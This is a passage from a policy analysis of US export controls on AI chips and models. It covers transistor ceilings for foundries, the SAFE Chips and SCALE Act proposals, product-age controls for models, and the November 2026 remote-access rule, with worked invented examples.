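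The 2025 rule therefore shifts the burden of proof. BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if the designer is in a trusted location and agrees to report information. Otherwise the foundry, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, can attest that the finished package has fewer transistors than a ceiling. That ceiling depends on the year:

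| Export completed in | With high-bandwidth memory | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No higher figure given |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The preamble doesn't mention 2028. Read literally, it would let a foundry use this route for a 33-billion-transistor chip in 2027 and again in 2029, but not in 2028. BIS presumably meant the ceiling of 35 billion to apply in both 2027 and 2028.

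BIS uses an estimate, so nobody has to count transistors:

Approximated transistor count = transistor density of the manufacturing process × die area

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, so leaving part of the die empty does not lower the count. On a process that fits 100 million, the ceiling of 30 billion transistors allows 300 square millimetres of silicon in the package, and 40 billion allows 400. The foundry knows its own process and the size of the die, so this figure is much easier to verify than performance.

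BIS probably scheduled the increases because chips for phones and personal computers gain transistors with each generation, and a fixed ceiling would put more and more of them under suspicion. It kept the ceiling at 30 billion for packages with high-bandwidth memory, which are the most likely to be AI chips. For other packages, the ceiling rises by only a third in four years. If transistor counts in ordinary chips grow faster than that, BIS will have to amend the schedule, and if they grow more slowly, designers of AI chips will have some extra room under the ceiling.

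BIS kept most of this framework when it changed the rules in November 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the presumption but narrowed the ways to overcome it, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. BIS says the change removes routes for designers in places that already need a licence for advanced AI chips. Its summary mentions no change to the transistor ceilings, so the schedule still appears to apply to designers who can use the packaging routes. The first increase is due on 1 January 2027.

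The 2025 rule also set time limits for individual companies. Until 13 April 2026, a designer in Taiwan or certain partner countries could count as authorised by meeting the location and reporting conditions. After that date it also had to apply for full approval, and its authorised status would end 180 days after it applied. This is the reverse of a product-age rule, because the designer starts out authorised and loses that status when the period ends. The designer chooses when to apply, but it depends on officials to respond within the 180 days.

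### A freeze: the SAFE Chips Act

A government can commit to loosening a control on a schedule or to waiting under a freeze. On 4 December 2025, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) in the U.S. Senate with four colleagues. The bill would require the Commerce Department to deny every application to export advanced data-centre chips to China and other foreign adversaries, or to companies based there.

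It defines an advanced chip partly by numbers written into the statute. A chip would be covered if it met any one of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 2,400 or more, with a performance density of 1.6 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 3.2 or more
- memory bandwidth of 4,100 gigabytes per second or more
- link bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more
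- memory and link bandwidth of 5,000 gigabytes per second or more in combination

Nvidia's H20 is below every one of these limits, in some cases only just. Its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, and adding the bandwidth of its links brings the total to 4,900. The H200 has more than three times the TPP that the bill would allow. The sponsors were evidently trying to set the limits just above the chip that the Trump administration was then prepared to let China buy. *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025) says that the bill "codifies into law the Trump Administration's current limits".

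Commerce could not change the numbers for 30 months after the bill became law. If it had become law on the day the senators introduced it, Commerce could have changed them on 4 June 2028 at the earliest. A majority of the End-User Review Committee, in which several departments vote, would also have to approve any change. At least 30 days before publishing the change, Commerce would have to brief two congressional committees and explain how the resulting sales would affect China's AI companies and its military and cyber capabilities.

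The bill covered in Bloomberg's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) sets no end date for the duty to deny licence applications. Only the definition of an advanced chip could change after 30 months. The article described the bill as halting licences for at least 30 months, which is less strict than the text.

The freeze bars tightening the numbers as well as loosening them. But the bill also covers any chip classified under BIS's existing list entry for advanced chips, so BIS could presumably still restrict more chips by amending that entry. It could not lift restrictions on a chip by amending the entry, because the numbers in the statute would still apply.

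Six weeks after the senators introduced the bill, BIS opened the H200 to case-by-case review, the kind of decision a freeze would have prevented. The drawback of a freeze is that officials must keep the limit in place even if circumstances change. If Chinese factories began making large numbers of chips better than the H20, American companies would go on losing sales while the control denied China less and less. In the 1990s, the supercomputer limit doubled about once a year, a pace that would raise a limit five- to sixfold in 30 months.

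Digital Policy Alert's tracking page for the Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act records no step after the bill's introduction. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Should governments date AI models?

Suppose the United States required a licence to export any AI model for the first twelve months after its release. The rule would be easy to administer. The developer knows the release date, the public announcement usually confirms it, and BIS would not need a testing laboratory or records of the computing power used in training. On the day of release, the developer could tell a foreign customer when the control would end. The developer would also gain nothing by making the model deliberately underperform on tests, since the scores would not affect whether it needed a licence.

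A period of control could also directly improve security. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, American companies and their allies could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before foreign attackers had it. Officials could base the length of the control on how long those repairs take.

The main objection is that a model's release date doesn't measure how dangerous it is. The rule would cover a weak translation model released yesterday but not a model released thirteen months ago that was excellent at breaking into computer networks. It would also burden small developers whose new products are far less capable than the leading models. Officials could exempt weak models by setting a minimum level of training compute or a minimum test score, but they would then need the measurements that using a date was meant to avoid.

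The reasoning behind the supercomputer limits also does not apply well to closed models. Old computers were hard to control because thousands had passed to new owners. A closed model's weights can stay on the developer's servers, and if the developer protects them, they are no harder to withhold after two years than on the first day. A product-age rule for models therefore needs a different justification, either that foreign developers will have caught up by the end of the period or that defenders will have prepared. Neither is certain to happen on time. A power company, for example, may still not have fixed a known flaw when a twelve-month control expires.

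If officials announced a cut-off in advance, developers and buyers could also act before it took effect. A developer could rush out an unfinished model as a "preview" and complete it later. Foreign buyers could stockpile chips, as BIS feared when it refused to delay its 2022 rule. Stockpiling model weights would be even easier, since a buyer needs only one copy. BIS could prevent this by announcing a cut-off on the day it takes effect, but honest companies would then have no time to prepare.

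A product-age rule gives developers a different reason to hurry, because an earlier release starts the clock sooner. A developer might release a limited version to a few American customers and spend the next twelve months improving it. When the control ended, it could export the improved version under the original name. Under a schedule, the easiest response is to wait. A foundry with a 33-billion-transistor chip ready in December 2026 might hold the shipment until January.

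### What counts as a new model

Any rule based on release dates therefore needs to define a new model. Officials can't rely on the product name, because the developer chooses it. They could count a model as new only if it comes from a fresh round of pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. But later training can also make a model much more capable, and under this definition the result would still count as an update.

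The European Commission faced a similar problem when it applied the AI Act to companies that modify other developers' models. Its 2025 guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. They treat the original developer's own later training as part of the same model. That rule would leave a serious gap in an export control based on age, because a developer could keep training an old model without resetting its age.

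An export rule could apply the one-third test to everybody. Heron took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, so an update that used more than about 6.7 × 10^25 would count as a new model. Its developer could then release three updates of 6 × 10^25 operations each, all below the threshold, that together add 1.8 × 10^26 operations, almost as much as the original training. To prevent this, the rule would have to add up all training since the last version that counted as a new model. Even then, a small amount of well-chosen training could improve the model greatly while staying below the threshold.

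A stricter definition would measure age separately for each file of weights. The developer would register a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters even one weight. After twelve months, the developer could export only that exact file. This would stop developers from passing off new models as old ones, and foreign customers could still buy the old version while newer ones remained under control.

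But foreign customers would also wait twelve months for corrections, including those that made the model safer. If officials exempted safety updates, developers would have a reason to label other improvements as safety-related. Compliance would be harder to check when the developer kept the weights and sold remote access, because officials would need to confirm which version of the model its servers were running.

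### Six months or twelve

The value of a product-age control depends on how soon foreign buyers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. Suppose open-weight models trail the best closed models by nine months. If an American developer releases a closed model on 1 January, someone publishes the weights of an equally good open model on 1 October.

A six-month control delays foreign buyers by six months. They can get the American model on 1 July, three months before the open one. A twelve-month control delays them by nine months, because they can use the open model from 1 October. For the remaining three months, the control mostly costs the developer sales. A permanent ban would also delay them by nine months.

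The delay is therefore whichever is shorter, the control period or the lag. Any time left over is redundant:

| Lag of open-weight models | Six-month control | Twelve-month control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months' delay, 3 redundant | 3 months' delay, 9 redundant |
| 7 months | 6 months' delay, 0 redundant | 7 months' delay, 5 redundant |
| 9 months | 6 months' delay, 0 redundant | 9 months' delay, 3 redundant |
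| 12 months | 6 months' delay, 0 redundant | 12 months' delay, 0 redundant |

Published estimates of the lag cover almost this whole range. In late 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it used an index that combines many benchmarks and put the average lag at about three months. In early 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open-weight ones, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. None of these figures covers the models released in the second half of 2026, so they are a poor basis for setting a control period now.

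An average lag between open and closed models can also hide differences between capabilities. An open model might match a closed one at mathematics after three months but still be a year behind at breaking into computer networks. A control meant to protect those networks should be based on the second lag, and measuring it requires capability tests. China's October 2026 draft uses a model's ranking at the time of export instead of a fixed period, but this also requires up-to-date measurements.

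The control might change the lag. Developers of open models can train them on the answers of stronger closed models, a method called distillation. If a control cut off foreign developers' access to those answers, the open equivalent might arrive later than 1 October, and a twelve-month control would waste less time than the table shows. The open equivalent could also arrive sooner if foreign customers could no longer buy the American model and put their money into a competitor.

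## The SCALE Act draft: a limit tied to China's own chips

A fixed performance limit goes out of date, and a schedule depends on forecasts that officials make years ahead. Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, wants officials to measure China's chip industry every year instead. American companies could then sell China chips that are at most slightly better than the ones it makes in quantity.

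### From a letter to a bill

Moolenaar proposed this "rolling technical threshold" in August 2025, in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wanted it to replace limits based on American products, such as a rule letting China buy a company's fourth-best chip. Those limits rise whenever American chips improve, even if Chinese factories have made no progress.

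Under his plan, intelligence agencies would assess each year what chips China could produce at "a commercially relevant scale", and BIS would allow sales of chips that were at most marginally better. BIS would compare chips on four measures it already used: TPP (its speed score), performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. A second limit would cap China's total AI computing power at 10 per cent of America's, because many weak chips together can provide a lot of computing power.

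In April 2026 Moolenaar turned the proposal into a bill. His discussion draft is dated 14 April, and the next day he introduced the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives with the same operative text. The bill quantifies the letter's vaguer terms, setting a marginal improvement at 10 per cent and a commercially relevant scale at a quarter of demand. It also halves the cap on total computing power, to 5 per cent.

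The bill has no cosponsors and has seen no action since its introduction, according to AIP's tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026*. In December the House included three other export control bills in its final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, relies on fixed performance limits. Like the SAFE Chips Act, Moolenaar's SCALE Act will lapse if it does not pass by early January.

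### How officials would set the ceiling

The bill would require a licence for every export of AI hardware to an "entity of concern". This is any company based in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or any company elsewhere in which owners from those countries hold more than 10 per cent. AI hardware means whatever BIS already lists as an advanced chip or computer, plus anything the Commerce Department adds. Nvidia's H20 is just below BIS's limits, so the bill would cover it only if Commerce added it.

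The trigger is therefore the type of hardware and the identity of the buyer. The annual ceiling is a licensing policy in the regulations' terms, because it determines which applications Commerce must refuse. The distinction between a trigger and a licensing policy hardly matters to a company whose chip is above the ceiling, since Commerce must refuse its application.

Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence would first have 180 days to publish the measures for comparing chips. These would have to include processing power, link bandwidth and "memory capacity bandwidth", which could mean the amount of memory, its speed or both. They would then have another 90 days to report to Congress on the quantity and quality of the AI hardware each country of concern produces. Commerce would have to set the first ceiling within a year of enactment and a new one at least once a year after that.

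The ceiling could not exceed 110 per cent of the performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip. To qualify, a chip would have to be designed by a Chinese company, made in China, and in sustained mass production at a volume that could meet at least 25 per cent of annual demand for AI hardware among all entities of concern. If no chip qualified, Commerce would have to refuse every application.

Suppose a Chinese company makes a chip, here called Kite, with a TPP of 10,000. A weaker chip, here called Wren, has a TPP of 5,000.

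| Year | Demand | Kite output | Kite's share | TPP ceiling if Wren also qualifies | TPP ceiling if Wren does not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 million | 960,000 | 24% | 5,500 | None: Commerce refuses everything |
| 2 | 4 million | 1.04 million | 26% | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 5 million | 1.2 million | 24% | 11,000 | Unclear |

Kite's output rises by only about 8 per cent between the first year and the second, but the ceiling doubles. If Wren does not qualify, American companies go from selling nothing to selling chips 10 per cent better than Kite.

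In the third year Kite's factories make more chips than ever, but demand has grown faster. Wren still qualifies, and the ceiling would ordinarily fall back to 5,500. The bill forbids a reduction unless Commerce tells Congress in writing that it is necessary to address a specific national security threat, so without that notice the ceiling stays at 11,000. If Wren did not qualify, two clauses would conflict, because one preserves the ceiling and the other orders Commerce to refuse every application when no chip qualifies. The refusal clause would probably prevail, since it applies whatever the ceiling is, but the bill should state this explicitly.

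A change of chip generation could also disqualify every chip for a year. If the old chip has dropped to 20 per cent of demand and its successor has only reached 20 per cent, neither counts, although together they could supply 40 per cent of the market.

Exports below the ceiling are subject to the 5 per cent cap. Commerce would add up all the AI hardware in the countries of concern, plus any hardware elsewhere that their companies can use remotely. If an export would take that total above 5 per cent of the hardware in the United States, Commerce would have to presume that it will refuse the licence. Suppose American data centres have the equivalent of 40 million standard chips, which makes the cap 2 million, and the countries of concern have 1.9 million. An order for 50,000 more would fit, but an order for 150,000 would not. China's own chips count towards the total, so if its factories added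 200,000, even the smaller order would be over the cap.

An exporter that passed both tests would still have to make certifications much like those in the January 2026 rule on the H200. Even then, Commerce could refuse, because the bill says nothing in it directs the department to approve a sale.

### Predictability, dependence and a 10 per cent margin

Supporters argue that the process would make controls more predictable. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) promises a standard based on "objective metrics". Nvidia could compare a chip with the published ceiling before applying, and Commerce would have less freedom to reverse itself, as it did over the H20 in 2025.

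But each ceiling might last only a year, which is less time than Nvidia needs to design a chip, and no company could reliably foresee a jump like Kite's. Nvidia would probably disable part of an existing chip each year to fit the new number. It could also improve whatever Commerce had not measured, as it did with the H20's memory. Commerce could not change the measures until two years after the first assessment, and then either of two congressional committees could block the change by objecting in writing. (The Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983, so that power might not survive a challenge.)

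A second argument is that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. The bill's statement of policy refers to "crowding out" Chinese chipmakers from their own market. This argument has some merit. The research group Epoch AI reports that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, largely because Nvidia's software is years ahead of that of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Huawei would improve its software faster if more of those laboratories used its Ascend chips and reported problems.

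The 25 per cent test works against this aim, though. It keeps American chips out while Chinese production is small, when competition would hurt Chinese chipmakers most. It lets American chips in once a Chinese product has reached a large scale, but by then many customers may have switched to Chinese chips. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market will fall from 39 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2026.

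The limit's effect also depends on how China responds. When Moolenaar first raised the idea, a critic quoted in Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously* (2025) doubted that Washington could create an "easily controllable dependency that China desperately wants to avoid". *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

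Supporters also say that a 10 per cent margin would give China only capabilities it could achieve alone. That is roughly true when comparing the specifications of single chips. In practice the margin would be wider, because Nvidia's software uses more of its chips' capacity. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers helping on site, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

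The margin also doesn't limit the number of chips sold, and quantity is China's main shortage. If the ceiling were a TPP of 8,800 and Nvidia sold China a million chips at that level, their combined processing power would equal that of about 560,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s, so the sale would add nearly two-thirds to it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States should sell China no AI chips at all. Khawam quotes his view of the H200 rule, that no permissive policy could be enforceable and also protect national security. Moolenaar would limit quantity with the 5 per cent cap.

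### Who gains from a wrong estimate

A laboratory can check a chip's TPP, but the 25 per cent test depends on estimates of what Chinese factories make and what Chinese companies want. Several parties would profit if officials got those estimates wrong.

American chipmakers gain if officials think Chinese output is high. Raising the estimate for Kite from 24 to 26 per cent opens a market. Because the ceiling normally cannot fall, the market stays open to stronger chips even if a later assessment finds that the estimate was too high, as long as some chip still qualifies. Advocates of sales already emphasise Chinese output. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, which opposed an earlier bill to restrict exports, said that Chinese makers of AI chips "are surging capacity" and would probably soon meet domestic demand. Opponents of sales gain from low estimates. Moolenaar's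 letter cited Commerce's projection that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips domestically in 2025. Either side may believe the estimate that favours it.

Chinese companies also have differing interests. Huawei benefits when Washington keeps Nvidia out of the Chinese market, so it gains if officials underestimate its output. Companies such as ByteDance and Tencent, which want American chips, gain if officials overestimate it. Huawei could also keep each of its chips below the 25 per cent threshold without hiding anything, by spreading production across several models. But it has commercial reasons to boast to customers. Its chairman Eric Xu claimed in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

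Even honest estimates of China's chip output differ widely. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips, four times Commerce's maximum. Part of the gap probably arises because Commerce was projecting domestic manufacture, while many of Huawei's chips contained dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis put the stockpile of those dies at more than 2.9 million. The SCALE Act excludes chips made outside China, so officials would need to know which factory made each batch. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* said that analysts don't know how many came from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

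Production figures are also easy to confuse because some count dies and others count chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives Huawei's 2026 target as up to 1.6 million dies. Huawei's main chips each contain two processing dies, so that would make about 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million.

Demand is even harder to estimate, because during a shortage sales figures count only the chips buyers managed to get. An official who measured demand by sales would overestimate every Chinese chip's share of it.

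### Where the ceiling would fall now

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, half the H100's. One version, the 950PR, uses slower, more plentiful memory, and the other, the 950DT, uses scarce high-bandwidth memory. Huawei is also still producing the older 910C, mostly from stockpiled parts. Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, but Epoch's own production totals imply that the 910C has a higher TPP, about 12,400. That is plausible because Huawei gave the 950 much smaller dies to reduce defects.

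The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of output and specifications. Its last column gives the highest annual demand at which each chip would still reach the 25 per cent threshold.

| Chip | 2026 output | TPP ceiling (110%) | Memory bandwidth ceiling (GB/s) | Highest demand at which it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 8,800 | 1,760 | 3 million chips |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 8,800 | 4,400 | 1.3 million chips |
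| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | About 13,600 | 3,520 | 1.7 million chips |

Only the 950PR comes close to qualifying. Bernstein expects Huawei to have about half of the Chinese market. If that means half of all chips sold, 1.5 million Ascends imply a market of 3 million, which would put the 950PR exactly on the threshold. But demand must be higher than sales, since Khawam reports that Chinese companies were struggling to get the millions of American chips they wanted.

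The bill also does not say whether to count demand in chips or in computing power. The 950PR's output equals about 380,000 H100s in computing power, so it would qualify only if total demand were below roughly 1.5 million H100s. Demand for millions of chips like the H200 would be well above that. Commerce might get a different answer if it treated the two versions of the 950 as one product, which would raise the output to 1.07 million chips. It would then have to choose which version's memory to use for the ceiling.

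On these figures, probably no Chinese chip qualifies today, and Commerce would refuse every application. Even if one did qualify, the H200 would be too powerful to export, because its TPP of 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second exceed every ceiling in the table. If the 950PR set the limit and Commerce applied each measure separately, even the 80-gigabyte version of Nvidia's A100 from 2020 would fail, because its memory bandwidth exceeds the resulting limit of 1,760 gigabytes per second.

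Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, could raise the ceiling. Huawei plans to sell it commercially in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), and the company's roadmap gives it twice the performance of the 950. That implies a TPP of 16,000 and a ceiling of 17,600, which the H200 would fall under. But the 960 would first have to reach a quarter of demand, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. After that, Huawei's output will depend on how much memory Chinese makers can supply and how much it can smuggle.

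The 5 per cent cap would block most sales. To keep the countries of concern under it, the United States would need at least 20 times their computing power. Rhodium Group estimates that on current policy the United States will have six or seven times as much as Chinese companies in 2027. Even if Washington enforced much tighter controls and Chinese production grew slowly, the United States would have only 17 times as much by 2030. China would therefore be over the cap throughout, and Commerce would have to presume that it should deny every application, including those for chips well below the ceiling.

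## The November 2026 remote-access rule: who the user is

The SCALE Act's cap would count chips outside China that Chinese companies can use remotely. BIS already restricts some of those chips under an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026. An advanced chip can now need a licence because of who will rent it, even if the data centre's owner has no connection to China. Moolenaar called the rule "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

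### Renting instead of buying

Since November 2023 BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself operates. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this still applied. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy H100s without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company without one.

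BIS itself issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies took advantage of this by renting chips. For example, iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company on a US blacklist, rented A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Tang and Tran call remote access "a path of least resistance" around the limits on shipping chips.

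The new rule narrows the old opinions without fully reversing them. It controls the chip, but the need for a licence depends on who the data centre's customers are. A company needs a licence to export a chip, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to a company from one of the embargoed countries. Under the EAR, a transfer includes a change in who uses an item or what they use it for, so a data centre may need a licence even if the chip doesn't move.

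The rule appears not to cover chips inside the United States, because nobody exports them, so a Chinese company could still rent them from a data centre in Ohio. The remote-access bill that the House passed in January would let BIS restrict such rentals too, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

### What counts as significant

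The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million. A customer passes it with 760 H100s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each, or with five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, at about 2.9 million per rack.

A customer just below the threshold could not train a leading model at one site, because 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. It could train a weaker but still useful model. DeepSeek says training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about five months on 750 H800s or H100s.

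The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental apparently makes no difference. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for a weekend is over the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year is under it. The rule is less clear about two unrelated Chinese customers that rent 500 each, because its preamble refers in some places to "an entity" and in others to "companies", so a cautious operator would add the two rentals together.

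There are more than 20 embargoed countries, including Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule treats Hong Kong as part of China and adds Macau by name.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user of a shopping site or social network. It says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption could benefit ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops language models. But a customer could rent 2,000 chips for recommendations and use the same chips at night to train a language model, and the operator might see only that the chips were in use.

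### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

The rule also adds a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

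Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence. BIS presumably trusts them more, and it can certainly punish them more easily. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the exclusion depends on monthly reports that the American companies must file. Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them.

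BIS has published little evidence for its choice of countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule contains no country-by-country account of diversion.

### A Malaysian data centre and its Chinese customer

Suppose Pelican, an invented Malaysian company, orders 2,000 H100s from an American server maker for a data centre in Johor. It plans to rent 1,000 of them to Teal, a Malaysian company that trains language models. Teal belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to an AI company in Hangzhou.

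The server maker first checks the chip and the destination. H100s are on BIS's list and Pelican is not American, so the sale needs a licence no matter who rents the chips. The server maker must also find out who owns Pelican, because a Chinese parent would trigger the 2023 requirement.

The server maker then has to ask who will use the chips. Pelican names Teal, and the server maker traces Teal's ownership through Singapore to Hangzhou. Teal's share of the chips has a TPP of 1,000 × 15,800, or 15.8 million, so the sale also needs a licence because of Teal. The server maker can't avoid this requirement by not asking. Under the EAR, knowing a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge from deliberate ignorance.

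The two requirements apply separately:

| Pelican's owner | H100s Teal rents | Teal's use | Licence because of Malaysia? | Licence because of Teal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian | 1,000 | Training models | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian | 700 | Training models | Yes | No |
| Malaysian | 1,000 | Shopping recommendations | Yes | No |
| American | 1,000 | Training models | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
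| American | 700 | Training models | No, with monthly reports | No |

BIS reviews applications involving customers like Teal case by case, so it could still approve the sale.

Pelican's own duties continue after the chips arrive. If it had only Malaysian customers at first and Teal approached it a year later, Pelican would need a licence before renting Teal more than the threshold. That would be true even if Pelican had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the American exporter. Pelican also has to keep a running total of what Teal rents. If Teal rented 700 H100s in Johor, with a TPP of 11.1 million, and then another 100 at a linked Pelican site in Thailand, the total would rise to 12.6 million.

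Pelican has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if it was renting 1,000 H100s to Teal before BIS published the rule. Morrison Foerster also says BIS made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of such earlier arrangements. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may therefore worry about their past conduct too.

### Shell companies and slow investigations

Like a date, this trigger doesn't require BIS to test any model, so a developer has nothing to gain from a low score. The exporter can answer most of the questions before shipment, when BIS can still stop the chips. The trigger also relates directly to American officials' fear that Chinese companies will use American chips to build advanced models that could help China's armed forces.

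The location of a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to its intentions, though. The rule treats a Chinese carmaker training driving software the same as a military contractor, and BIS has to distinguish between them when it reviews the applications.

Hidden ownership is a more serious weakness. Teal's parent could have a friendly Malaysian businessman hold the shares, or lend money to a company that it controls by private agreement. BIS tells data centres and exporters to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the embargoed countries, which covers more than where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. But Pelican cannot force a Singaporean holding company to hand over documents, so it can only refuse the business and lose the revenue.

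BIS has had trouble with ownership triggers before. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to firms in which they owned at least a half share. That November it suspended the change until 9 November 2026, and it may extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Without hiding anything, Teal could also stay below the threshold at each site by renting 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, for a total of 2,100. It could not easily use them all for one large training run, but it could run finished models or separate experiments. If Teal connected the three sites itself, they might count as linked, but the operators might not know. Resellers cause a similar problem because the rule covers indirect access, so Pelican has to know its customers' customers.

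Honest operators bear most of the cost of this checking. A small Malaysian data centre may have to hire lawyers to trace ownership or turn away every customer with a Chinese connection, while a large American cloud company already has such lawyers.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, gives some idea of how quickly the government can enforce such rules. Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce agents and Singaporean police made on-site checks in June 2025. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

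Staffing may not have been the only cause of delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the November rule, although BIS must enforce it. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

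The suspected diversion would have been illegal under the old rules too. A licence requirement affects companies that apply for licences, and a smuggler willing to lie about where servers are going could also lie about who is renting them. The rule will probably do most to stop the open, previously lawful rentals by large companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia.

### Could a trigger depend on the developer?

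*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, also proposes a trigger based on a company, but uses the company that develops the model. A law might cover any developer whose annual spending on AI research or on computing power exceeded a set amount. The proposal concerns American developers' duties under domestic regulation, not export controls.

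They mainly argue that a model's properties are a poor basis for deciding whom to regulate. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that did better at coding and mathematics than many leading models. It almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Models of this kind improve when they spend longer on each answer, and training compute does not include that work. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data.

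Ball and Ramakrishnan are also sceptical of using dangerous properties as the trigger, because researchers disagree about which ones matter and how to measure them. They want regulation to start earlier and help produce evidence on both questions. Only five to ten American firms develop the most advanced systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a spending threshold could identify them fairly easily.

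Some of these advantages would also apply to export controls. Heron's developer could not avoid a spending trigger by training more efficiently or by making Heron fail a test. The developer might move research into a separate company, but the law could add up spending across companies with the same owner.

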